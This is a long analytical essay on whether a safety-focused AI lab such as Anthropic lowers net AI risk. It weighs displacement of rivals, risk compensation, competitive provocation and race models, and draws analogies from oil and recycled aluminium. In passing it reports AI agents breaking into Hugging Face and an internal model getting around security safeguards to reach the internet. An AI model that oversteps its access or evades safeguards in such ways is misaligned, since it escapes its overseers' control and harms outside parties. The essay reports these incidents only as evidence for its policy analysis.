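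The world also loses the safety work that displaced rivals would have done. If they would have done the same research as the lab, *e* already covers the loss. If they would have done different research, the simplest correction is to subtract its value from *R*, because the rivals' work would have been less harmful on balance than it looked. Suppose their different safety research would have removed 1 point of risk. Then *R* falls from 10 to 9, and the break-even fraction rises from 0.6 to 0.67. The correction is small if rivals neglect safety, so it is larger for a lab that mostly displaces Google DeepMind than for one that mostly displaces a company with no safety team.

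### Carlsmith's verdict on Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* avoids one-sided accounting and still takes the "first-pass view" that Anthropic is net positive in expectation. He thinks that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some valuable things, that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that these outweigh its "marginal role" in making the race worse, shortening timelines and contributing to risky development.

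Both parts of Carlsmith's argument compare the world with the company to a world without it. "Marginal role" corresponds roughly to *L* − *dR*, the harm left after displacement. The claim about valuable actions means that *e* is low, because outsiders can't do these things and other frontier companies probably won't. Carlsmith doesn't quantify any of this.

He gives examples of the good actions in a footnote:

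- setting and promoting good industry norms
- doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing it as a public good
- studying and publicizing frightening model behaviour
- switching to a great deal of automated alignment research (safety research done by AI systems) at the right time
- advocating the right regulations and pauses
- understanding the technical situation and explaining it to the public and to decision-makers
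- "freaking out" at the right time, if that becomes appropriate
- pushing AI development in wise directions generally

Carlsmith's other support is his comparison of the world with and without Anthropic. Its two caveats, about what the staff would otherwise do and about the concentration of safety talent, are largely about *e*, and he counts the second as an argument that Anthropic might be net negative. *e* is higher if an alignment researcher would otherwise have done similar work at Google DeepMind, and lower if they would have left the field. If they would have done *better* work at a university or a government institute, that part of *e* is greater than 1, so the company gets negative credit for research that looks like a benefit. Carlsmith evidently takes something like this last case seriously, since he worries about groupthink and about people becoming less willing to criticize their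 employer.

The favourable verdict also comes with a very grim view of the technology. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that what companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important role in that. These views are consistent because net risk is the difference between the risk with Anthropic and the risk without it, and both may be very high.

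### Which of these would somebody else have done?

Alignment research on frontier models is probably the easiest safety benefit to replace. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Companies want to protect their brands and avoid lawsuits, so if one researcher doesn't train a model to avoid harmful actions, the company will pay another to do it. The essay concludes that such work has roughly zero impact. It makes exceptions for people who do the job better because they care about the problem, not just a good safety score, and for research that helps prevent extinction but has little commercial value.

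That argument concerns a worker inside a company, but it extends fairly naturally to a lab inside an industry, because OpenAI and Google have similar commercial reasons. It also implies that *e* changes over time. According to the essay, those reasons became much stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several companies might now do safety research that only Anthropic would have paid for in 2021, so an estimate of *e* based on Anthropic's early work is probably too low for its current work.

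It is harder to judge whether demonstrations of frightening behaviour would have happened anyway. Outside researchers can test public models, but usually only the developer can study a model before release, and it has an obvious motive to keep bad results quiet. But accidents at rival companies can also provide such evidence, without a safety-motivated lab having to produce it. For example, a lobbyist in Germany, a friend of the equilibrium essay's writer, finds that politicians are often shocked by a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident.

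Explaining the technical situation to officials gets easier to replace as outsiders gain access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent testers with access similar to an employee's. If every frontier company admitted them, the public would depend less on any one lab's candour. (The lab might deserve some credit for the practice spreading, of course.)

Advocacy for regulation looks less replaceable, at least by other companies, which often have a financial reason to lobby against it. Campaign groups do this work too, and the equilibrium essay recommends funding them. But Carlsmith points out that Anthropic's position as an industry leader makes its technical views on misalignment unusually credible, and a campaign group can't easily match that credibility. Influence over policy can also do harm. A draft AI bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have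 overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. If he is right, this part of *B* might be zero or negative, and whether others would replace it would hardly matter.

Automated alignment research at the right moment and a well-timed public alarm are mostly in the future. Few rivals seem likely to do either at great expense, so *e* is low, but each benefit has to be multiplied by the chance that Anthropic would do it. Carlsmith is wary of stories in which the company does good things that significantly hurt its commercial success, especially if they would cripple it. The idea of pushing AI in wise directions is too vague to test.

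Rivals have the most reason to do safety work that pays for itself, whether or not a safety-focused lab exists. They are less likely to do expensive safety work if the lab doesn't, but the lab is also most tempted to skip that work. The credit a lab deserves for safety therefore depends heavily on whether it accepts losses that its rivals wouldn't.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei made a case of this sort on X in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized the company's response to the backlash over the leaked bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They included its role in SB 53, a Californian AI safety law; strict biological safeguards that rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it; a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled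 companies; and a four-month delay in the general release of its Mythos-class models.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to make several of them. But how much a decision hurt the company doesn't show how much risk it removed. Amodei estimates that the Mythos delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay made Anthropic's own activity slower and more careful, so it lowers *L* and shouldn't be counted again in *B*. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but it could only briefly keep the capability from spreading.

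Calvin's list of complaints included an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, and they probably are. But a frontier lab's ordinary business is frontier activity, so it belongs in *L* whatever the company's motives.

Amodei's main argument for accepting that extra activity is the "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly shows that it can be done and puts pressure on others to match it. He says this pressure is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how this works in recruiting. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates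 have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The essay claims that a company run this way can make overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. It also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still partly works for a company that isn't leading.

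So a lab has to ask whether the added influence is worth the added activity. Suppose a lab could stay behind the frontier with *L* = 3.75, *R* = 5 and a gross safety benefit of 1, or move to the frontier and double both *L* and *R*. If *d* is 0.5, the move adds 3.75 points of risk through the lab's own work and removes 2.5 by displacing rivals, so it raises risk by 1.25 points overall. If *e* is also 0.5, the gross benefit has to more than triple, from 1 to 3.5, to offset that increase, even though the lab's frontier work only doubles.

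That could be true, because one lab's good example can affect the whole industry. If rivals' work carries 47 points of conduct risk, as in the earlier example, a practice that made their work 5 percent safer would cut that risk by more than 2 points. Even modest copying by rivals could therefore account for a large part of a lab's safety benefit.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, but it is thin. Amodei has seen the recruitment effect from the inside, but he has a stake in the conclusion, and his essay refers to the practice only as "X". CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. That carries some weight because CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed and so has little reason to flatter the company. However, Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, notes that rival labs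 could have adopted similar safety frameworks anyway because they face the same regulatory pressure.

Better evidence of the lab's influence would be a named rival adopting a specific practice that no regulator was asking for, soon after losing recruits or customers because it lacked that practice. Even then, the lab should get credit only for how much sooner the change happened. If regulators would have imposed the same practice two years later, the lab's contribution was two years of better conduct by the rival.

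Companies can copy weaker practices too. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to supplement its safety policy with a looser "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. If recruits and reporters hold other companies to the standard Anthropic sets, a weaker standard at Anthropic also reduces the pressure on those companies.

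### When safer systems invite more risk

A safety benefit that nobody else would have provided can still shrink once developers respond to it. Economists call this risk compensation. In the classic example, a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset car safety improvements by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to an AI lab that benefits from outsiders' safety work.

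In his model, outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The lab then chooses a level of capability, *C*, which also covers how widely it deploys the system. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a payoff of *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The lab therefore maximizes

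exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

If *S* is greater than *k*, setting the derivative to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k*. Otherwise the lab deploys nothing. These are the results for *k* = 1.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the lab chooses (*C*) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if *C* stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

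Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent if the lab kept its capability the same. But the lab responds by tripling its capability, which lowers the chance to 47 percent. This choice is reasonable by the lab's own standards, since its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. If *k* is 0, the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work outsiders do.

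Aeroplanes show how making a technology safer can lead to more accidents. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements made mass flying possible, which led to more accidents. Later improvements did make flying safer overall, because pilots and passengers had little to gain from more reckless flights.

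For AI too, compensation can be more than complete only if life without deployment is better than a catastrophe and the lab is holding back a lot because of safety concerns. A lab already going as fast as it can has no restraint to give up. A commenter on Trammell's essay made this objection in 2024. Trammell largely agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but thought that could well change as systems became more dangerous. He expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond, and he doesn't claim to know how large it is for AI.

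The Mythos release suggests that at least one lab has since started to hold models back. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Those safeguards presumably made each use of the models safer, but they also allowed many more uses. If a lab publishes methods like these, its rivals may also release dangerous models sooner. Trammell gives a possible older example: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This makes models more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

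In the example with *B* = 3 and *e* = 0.5, the lab has 1.5 points of credit. If developers offset a third of that by taking more risks, 1 point remains and *d*\* rises from 0.6 to 0.65. If they more than offset it, so that the safety work adds half a point of risk on net, *d*\* rises to 0.8.

The effect depends on the type of safety work. Trammell recommends policies that cap capability, and evaluations that correct a developer who underestimates the danger, because neither gives developers more reason to push capabilities further. Carlsmith's list includes some work of this kind, such as advocating for regulation and demonstrating frightening AI behaviour. Alignment methods that any company can use are much more vulnerable to risk compensation, and they are also the safety work that rivals had the strongest commercial reasons to do anyway.

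## How a new lab changes its rivals' behaviour

Companies tend to respond when a new competitor arrives. An established AI lab could do more frontier work than it had planned, or take less care over all its work. Both responses raise risk, but an estimate of the new lab's effect should count them separately, because the first adds frontier work and the second makes all of the established lab's work riskier.

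Extra work by rivals lowers the displacement fraction, *d*. Suppose a new lab does 10 units of frontier work and takes 6.5 units away from its rivals by hiring their engineers and buying chips they wanted. Then *d* is 0.65, which is break-even in the worked example with *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10 and *B* = 1, where *B* is again the benefit left after subtracting what others would have provided. If the rivals then do 3 more units to keep up, *d* falls to 0.35 and the lab adds 3 points of risk. If they instead do 9.5 more units, *d* falls to −0.3 and the lab adds 9.5 points.

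A loss of care affects everything the rivals do, including work they would have done anyway. The provocation cost, *K*, is the risk this adds:

net risk = *L* − *dR* − *B* + *K*

*d*\* = (*L* − *B* + *K*) / *R*

Suppose the rivals do 80 units of work that carry half a point of conduct risk each, for a total of 40 points. If competition raises that risk by 5 percent, *K* is 2 and the break-even fraction, *d*\*, rises from 0.65 to 0.85. If competition raises it by 8.75 percent, *K* is 3.5 and *d*\* is 1. Above that, no displacement fraction from 0 to 1 makes the lab favourable. The lab's own conduct risk is only 2.5 points, so a fairly small change in its rivals' conduct can add more risk than the lab's own conduct does.

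This also holds for good influence. Amodei describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real" but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. Both races affect the same 40 points. If a lab's example makes rivals 5 percent safer while its competition makes them 5 percent less safe, the effects cancel. Judging the lab's overall effect therefore requires evidence of how its competition affected rivals, as well as evidence that they copied its safeguards.

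Some reactions can be counted in either *d* or *K*, depending on how frontier activity is defined. When a third lab enters Gan's main scenario, the first two each raise capability research from 11 to 50 percent of their computing power. Suppose each lab has 100 units of computing power. If frontier activity means capability research, the rivals' combined total rises from 22 units to 100 while the new lab does 50, so *d* = (22 − 100)/50 = −1.56. If it means all computing power, *d* is 0, because the rivals only moved computing power from serving customers to research, and the harm from that shift belongs in *K*. Either method works if nobody counts the harm twice.

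### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition makes AI developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

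A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

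*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With *e* and *μ* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With three teams, the safety level falls to 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. The third team makes the others less careful because each now wins less often, and so is harmed less often by its own recklessness, while reducing safety still gives it as large an advantage as before.

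The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know and how much skill matters. With enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
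| Its own capability | 6 | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 16% | 22% |

The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. At full enmity, going from two teams to three reduces the danger once *μ* is above about 5. Frontier labs can see each other's public models but not their unreleased ones, so the real situation is somewhere between private and public information.

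The level of enmity between teams can matter more than the number of teams. If no team knows anyone's capability and *μ* is 1, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent for two teams with an enmity of 1. A new lab that reduced enmity across the whole field could in principle make up for the competitive pressure it adds, while a hostile one would increase the risk by adding both pressure and enmity.

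None of these percentages is an estimate of *K* for an actual lab. The model gives all teams the same preferences, so it has no safety-motivated entrant, and it leaves out the acceleration cost. It also compares *n* teams with *n* + 1, which is the right comparison only if the lab adds a competitor. If another start-up would have taken its place, the number of teams is the same with or without the lab. If its founders would have stayed at OpenAI and built much the same models there, the lab adds a team even though *d* could be high. High displacement therefore doesn't guarantee a low provocation cost.

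Displacement could cause some of the provocation. According to UChicago News, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, because they can then work on safety as well as speed. If the reverse holds, a new lab in a small industry would make its rivals less careful by taking staff and chips from them. In a crowded industry, taking resources from rivals would make them safer.

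Competition can also make risk compensation worse. In a model that the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web tool, companies use shared safety advances to outperform each other, which can cancel the whole benefit. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. That loss already reduces *B*, so including it in *K* would count it twice.

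### Two competitors or three

Some people debating Anthropic on AI safety forums argue that a race between two companies leaves more room for safety than a race among three. If all have equal chances, a company in a two-way race is one and a half times as likely to win as a company in a three-way race, so it gets more of the benefit from making the winning system safe. Two companies should also find it easier to agree to slow down.

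Gan's model gives some support to both points. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Each extra lab adds a competitor to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total hazard for which each lab is responsible.

Adding labs can also make rivals less likely to slow down when one lab does. When one of several evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others' response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. With two labs, the other slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than 3 times what each lab keeps regardless, and with five, only if it is more than 15 times. Below those levels, they speed up.

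But the argument is weaker if the field is already crowded. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a third team raises the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points, while a sixth raises it by only 3. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. In that version, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and eases as more join, although total risk keeps rising up to five labs, the most he tested. Someone who counts xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers as serious contenders should therefore expect less provocation from Anthropic than someone who thinks only OpenAI and Google matter.

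### Zarkesh's charges against Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race". He thinks it did so by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers through distillation, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI).

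Anthropic's own progress is already counted in *L*, so the charge that it pushed the frontier mostly restates the disagreement about displacement. But that progress may also provoke rivals if it puts them behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a two-player game where they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. Companies may not behave like people in an experiment, but if they do, a lab that takes the lead will have a higher *K* than one that stays slightly behind. Zarkesh says Anthropic once meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, but later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

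Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers do more frontier work because they can distill Claude, Anthropic's *d* falls, and a large enough effect would make it negative. How far it falls depends on what they would have done without Claude. They might have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models instead, in which case Anthropic contributed only what they couldn't have learned from those models. Copying an ability may take much less computing power than discovering it, so an estimate of *d* based on computing power could stay almost the same while Chinese models got months closer to the frontier.

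The pressure on OpenAI and Google is the clearest case of provocation. If they expanded their research programmes in response to Anthropic, *d* is lower, and if they moved people and chips from safer projects into recursive self-improvement, *K* is higher. Both companies had their own reasons to automate research, so Anthropic's effect depends on how much of that work they would have put off without it.

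Zarkesh offers no figures for any of this, but he says he has had hundreds of conversations since leaving, including with employees of other labs, so his view of their motives is worth more than a guess from inside one company. He credits Anthropic with useful alignment research, raising awareness of the risks, and some costly unilateral decisions. He is more worried about its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China, which he believes have hampered cooperation. In the race model, this would count as a lab raising enmity.

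### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doesn't believe that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down and races only because the others do. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that too many of them don't believe in the risks or may not care. He expects the other companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

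He went further. Even if everybody who shares his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, because the remaining companies would "snap up" the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown itself but thinks the overall result would be worse. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, one of its founders, and has a large financial stake in the company.)

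In the terms used here, Karnofsky claims that *d* is high and *K* is low, and his defence of Anthropic depends on both. If rivals ignored Anthropic, *K* would be zero, but so would *d*. His defence therefore requires rivals that are eager enough to take over a departing lab's work but become no more careful once it has gone. An ambitious company that is short of chips and engineers could behave this way.

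But a company that wants to win can still respond to pressure. Wiblin suggested that even companies that aren't worried about catastrophe might hold back a release to avoid a public relations crisis, and do so less when competition is fierce. Karnofsky replied that most of the effect of Anthropic leaving would come from having fewer people working on capabilities. That could be right if the other labs are already going as fast as they can, and in Gan's model a fifth lab adds no risk for that reason. But if OpenAI could still go faster, for example by skipping a few weeks of testing, a new competitor can make it do so, whatever its executives believe about extinction.

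*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that rivals may be determined or reluctant racers, depending on the level of risk. In its model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm weighs the extra profit from further progress against the chance of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 5 percent and carries a 1 percent risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 10 percent, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

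A real company acts on how large it believes the risk is, so Karnofsky's unworried competitors would keep going even if the danger were high. His argument gets weaker as they become more worried. In the model, two firms race until disaster when each thinks the other is quite likely to be a type that never stops, even if both would have been willing to stop. If Anthropic is too pessimistic about its competitors, it can therefore help cause the race it expects, which is close to Zarkesh's complaint.

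### Have the rivals changed?

Some evidence since July 2025 counts against Karnofsky's description. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked in an interview whether he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Zarkesh also points out that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, with no assurance that others would do the same. He accepts that OpenAI might favour speed limits based on this measure for commercial reasons.

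A company gives up little by saying publicly that it wants a joint slowdown, and saying so doesn't mean it would slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because they delayed its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. These pauses show that OpenAI slows down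 in response to some dangers. But it was reacting to its own accidents, so they are weak evidence of how it reacts to Anthropic.

### What would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be how rivals respond when Anthropic changes its pace for reasons that don't also affect them. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI and Google should test for longer or postpone training if Zarkesh is right about competitive pressure, but keep to their plans or try to take the lead if Karnofsky is right.

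Anthropic's current delay is a rough version of this test. The company has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and says no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main scenario, rivals respond only partly to a much larger and longer change. If one of three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from holding all three labs to the same limit.

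The result will be hard to interpret, though. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on superintelligence on the day Anthropic announced the delay, and both companies face the same political pressure, so a slowdown at OpenAI over the winter would have several possible explanations. Anthropic also keeps its engineers and chips during the six-week pause, so rivals can't acquire them, and the delay can therefore show something about *K* but not much about *d*.

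Rivals' internal schedules would be better evidence. Suppose OpenAI plans eight weeks of safety testing for a model and Anthropic then releases a stronger one by surprise. If OpenAI repeatedly responded to such releases by cutting its testing to five or six weeks, Anthropic would be making OpenAI less careful, even if nobody at OpenAI had ever wanted to slow down. If the schedules hardly changed, Karnofsky would be right that one more competitor has little effect on how carefully the others work. Outsiders can't see these schedules now, but embedded evaluators probably could.

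## Measured displacement in other industries

Oil producers, coal miners and the officials who license them have long argued that if they don't produce a fuel, somebody else will. Economists can test that claim against decades of data on prices and output, far more than anyone has for frontier AI. They try to estimate the displacement fraction, which is the share of one producer's output that others would have supplied in its absence. Researchers on fossil fuels call this market leakage, and researchers on recycling call it the displacement rate.

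### The supply-and-demand formula

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one producer adds another million. The price falls because nobody wants the extra oil at the old price. Some buyers then use more, and some other producers pump less. Let the elasticity of supply, *Es*, be the percentage by which other producers cut output when the price falls by 1 percent, and let the elasticity of demand, *Ed*, be the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases.

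If *Es* is 0.6 and *Ed* is 0.4, a 1 percent fall in price cuts other producers' output by about 0.6 million barrels and raises consumption by 0.4 million. Together these changes absorb the million barrels added. Other producers cut 0.6 barrels for each barrel added, so *d* is 0.6.

More generally, suppose the new output is *x* percent of the market and the price falls by *p* percent. The price stops falling when the two responses absorb all the new output:

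*x* = *Es* × *p* + *Ed* × *p*

Other producers' cut is *Es* × *p*, and dividing it by *x* gives the share displaced:

*d* = *Es* / (*Es* + *Ed*)

The size of the price change cancels out. If both elasticities were ten times smaller, the price would have to fall ten times as far, but *d* would still be 0.6.

The formula also works when a producer leaves, which raises the price, so other producers supply more and buyers use less. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives it for the closure of an oil field, with any number of producing and consuming regions. The derivation doesn't require perfect competition, only that a higher price leads producers to supply more and buyers to want less.

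The share can be exactly 1 only in two extreme cases. In the first, buyers want the same amount of oil at any price (*Ed* = 0), so other producers make the whole adjustment. In the second, the slightest fall in price makes other producers withdraw as much oil as the newcomer adds, so the price never moves. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. Drivers can travel less or buy electric cars, and if supply were perfectly responsive, changes in demand would never affect the oil price.

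A share close to 1 is much easier to get than a share of exactly 1. With *Ed* at 0.4, an *Es* of 3.6 gives 0.9. So it could well be true of some industry that others would replace most of a producer's lost output, but saying they would replace all of it is a much stronger claim.

### Closing an oil field, or building a pipeline

Prest and colleagues studied how much closing an oil field helps the climate, which depends on how much of the lost oil other producers replace. Nobody can observe this directly, because if a well in New Mexico shuts and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more, no record connects the two. They therefore relied on elasticities from published studies, using long-run values because neither drillers nor drivers can adjust much within a few months. Their 21 estimates for demand average 0.33 and their nine for supply average 0.42, which gives a *d* of 0.56.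 When they drew 10,000 random pairs from the same estimates, the average *d* was 0.57.

They also accounted for differences in emissions between types of oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions over its life cycle, compared with 520 for an average barrel. If average oil replaces 57 percent of the output of a closed oil-sands field, the closure avoids about 650 − 0.57 × 520, or roughly 350 kilograms per barrel. If the replacement comes from other oil sands, it avoids only 280. This is the same calculation as *L* − *dR* for an AI lab, with emissions in place of risk.

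Across 1.53 million simulations with different fields and elasticities, closing a field reduced emissions in nearly 99 percent of cases. Other producers would replace more than half the oil, but producing it still typically does 40 to 50 percent of the harm it would do if they replaced none. An oil company has no equivalent of a lab's safety benefit to weigh against that harm.

*Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) examined a proposed pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels a day from the oil sands towards the US Gulf coast. It estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels and that other producers would cut back by only 0.4. Depending on how much new production the pipeline caused, it would add between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of emissions a year.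 The US State Department had estimated 1 to 27 million tonnes, but *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure* (Davis, 2014) notes that this estimate left out the effect on the world oil market.

Levi, a critic, objected that some of Erickson and Lazarus's reasoning relied on low oil prices, at which other producers would respond much more to price changes. In a reply published by their research institute, SEI, Erickson and Lazarus accepted that supply elasticity could be 0.85 at those prices instead of 0.13. That would roughly halve the maximum effect, to 54 million tonnes.

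Applying the formula to both sets of elasticities gives a wide range:

| Elasticities used | *Es* | *Ed* | Share displaced (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prest and colleagues, averages | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Prest and colleagues, lowest supply and highest demand | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Prest and colleagues, highest supply and lowest demand | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Erickson and Lazarus, central case | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
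| Erickson and Lazarus, low oil price | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The estimate of *d* also depends on which studies researchers trust. Prest and colleagues dropped three estimates of demand elasticity as implausible, ranging from 0.04 to 1.21. Combined with their average supply elasticity, the lowest would give a *d* of 0.91 and the highest a *d* of 0.26.

The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the pipeline's oil would have reached the market by another route, such as rail. In an earlier working paper, Erickson and Lazarus considered cases in which all, half or none of it would have. If half would have, only half of each barrel the pipeline carries is new oil. Other producers respond only to the new oil, cutting back by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 barrels, so total displacement is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 barrels.

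A lab's *d* can have the same two parts. Its founders might have done some of the work at another company, and rivals then respond to the rest. An estimate that looks only at the founders, or only at competition for customers, misses the other part.

### Recycled aluminium

Environmental assessments of recycling often assume that each kilogram of recycled metal prevents the production of a kilogram of new metal. *A Market-Based Framework for Quantifying Displaced Production from Recycling or Reuse* (Zink, Geyer and Startz, 2016) proposed a way to estimate how much production is actually prevented, and their later paper, *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling*, applied it to US aluminium. Their displacement rate is defined in the same way as *d*, with recycled metal in place of the lab and new metal in place of its rivals.

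They treated new and recycled aluminium as separate products with separate prices. Using annual data from 1971 to 2013, they estimated how supply and demand for each respond to price. Because prices and quantities affect each other, they used outside influences such as wages and energy costs to separate the two effects. They then simulated a lasting 5 percent increase in the supply of recycled aluminium and compared the results with a simulation without the increase.

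The median displacement rate was 12 percent at first and 7 percent after 15 years. The extra recycled metal may instead have made aluminium cheaper and so increased its use, or it may have replaced other materials such as steel and plastic. The estimates are very uncertain, and negative values are well within the range. But full displacement looked unlikely, with a probability of under 5 percent in the main version of the model and only slightly more in another.

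Displacement depended heavily on why recycling grew. When the researchers simulated stronger demand for recycled aluminium, production of both recycled and new aluminium rose, and 87 percent of the estimated displacement rates were negative. Stronger demand makes recycled metal more expensive, so some buyers switch to new metal. Similarly, an AI lab that gets more people interested in buying AI may bring its rivals more customers, unlike one that wins customers from them.

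Zink and colleagues stress that these figures are preliminary. Their model covers only the United States and doesn't let imports and exports respond to prices, though aluminium is heavily traded. They recommend that studies of recycling at least report the break-even displacement rate, which is also useful for a lab whose *d* nobody can measure well.

### The coal-leasing case

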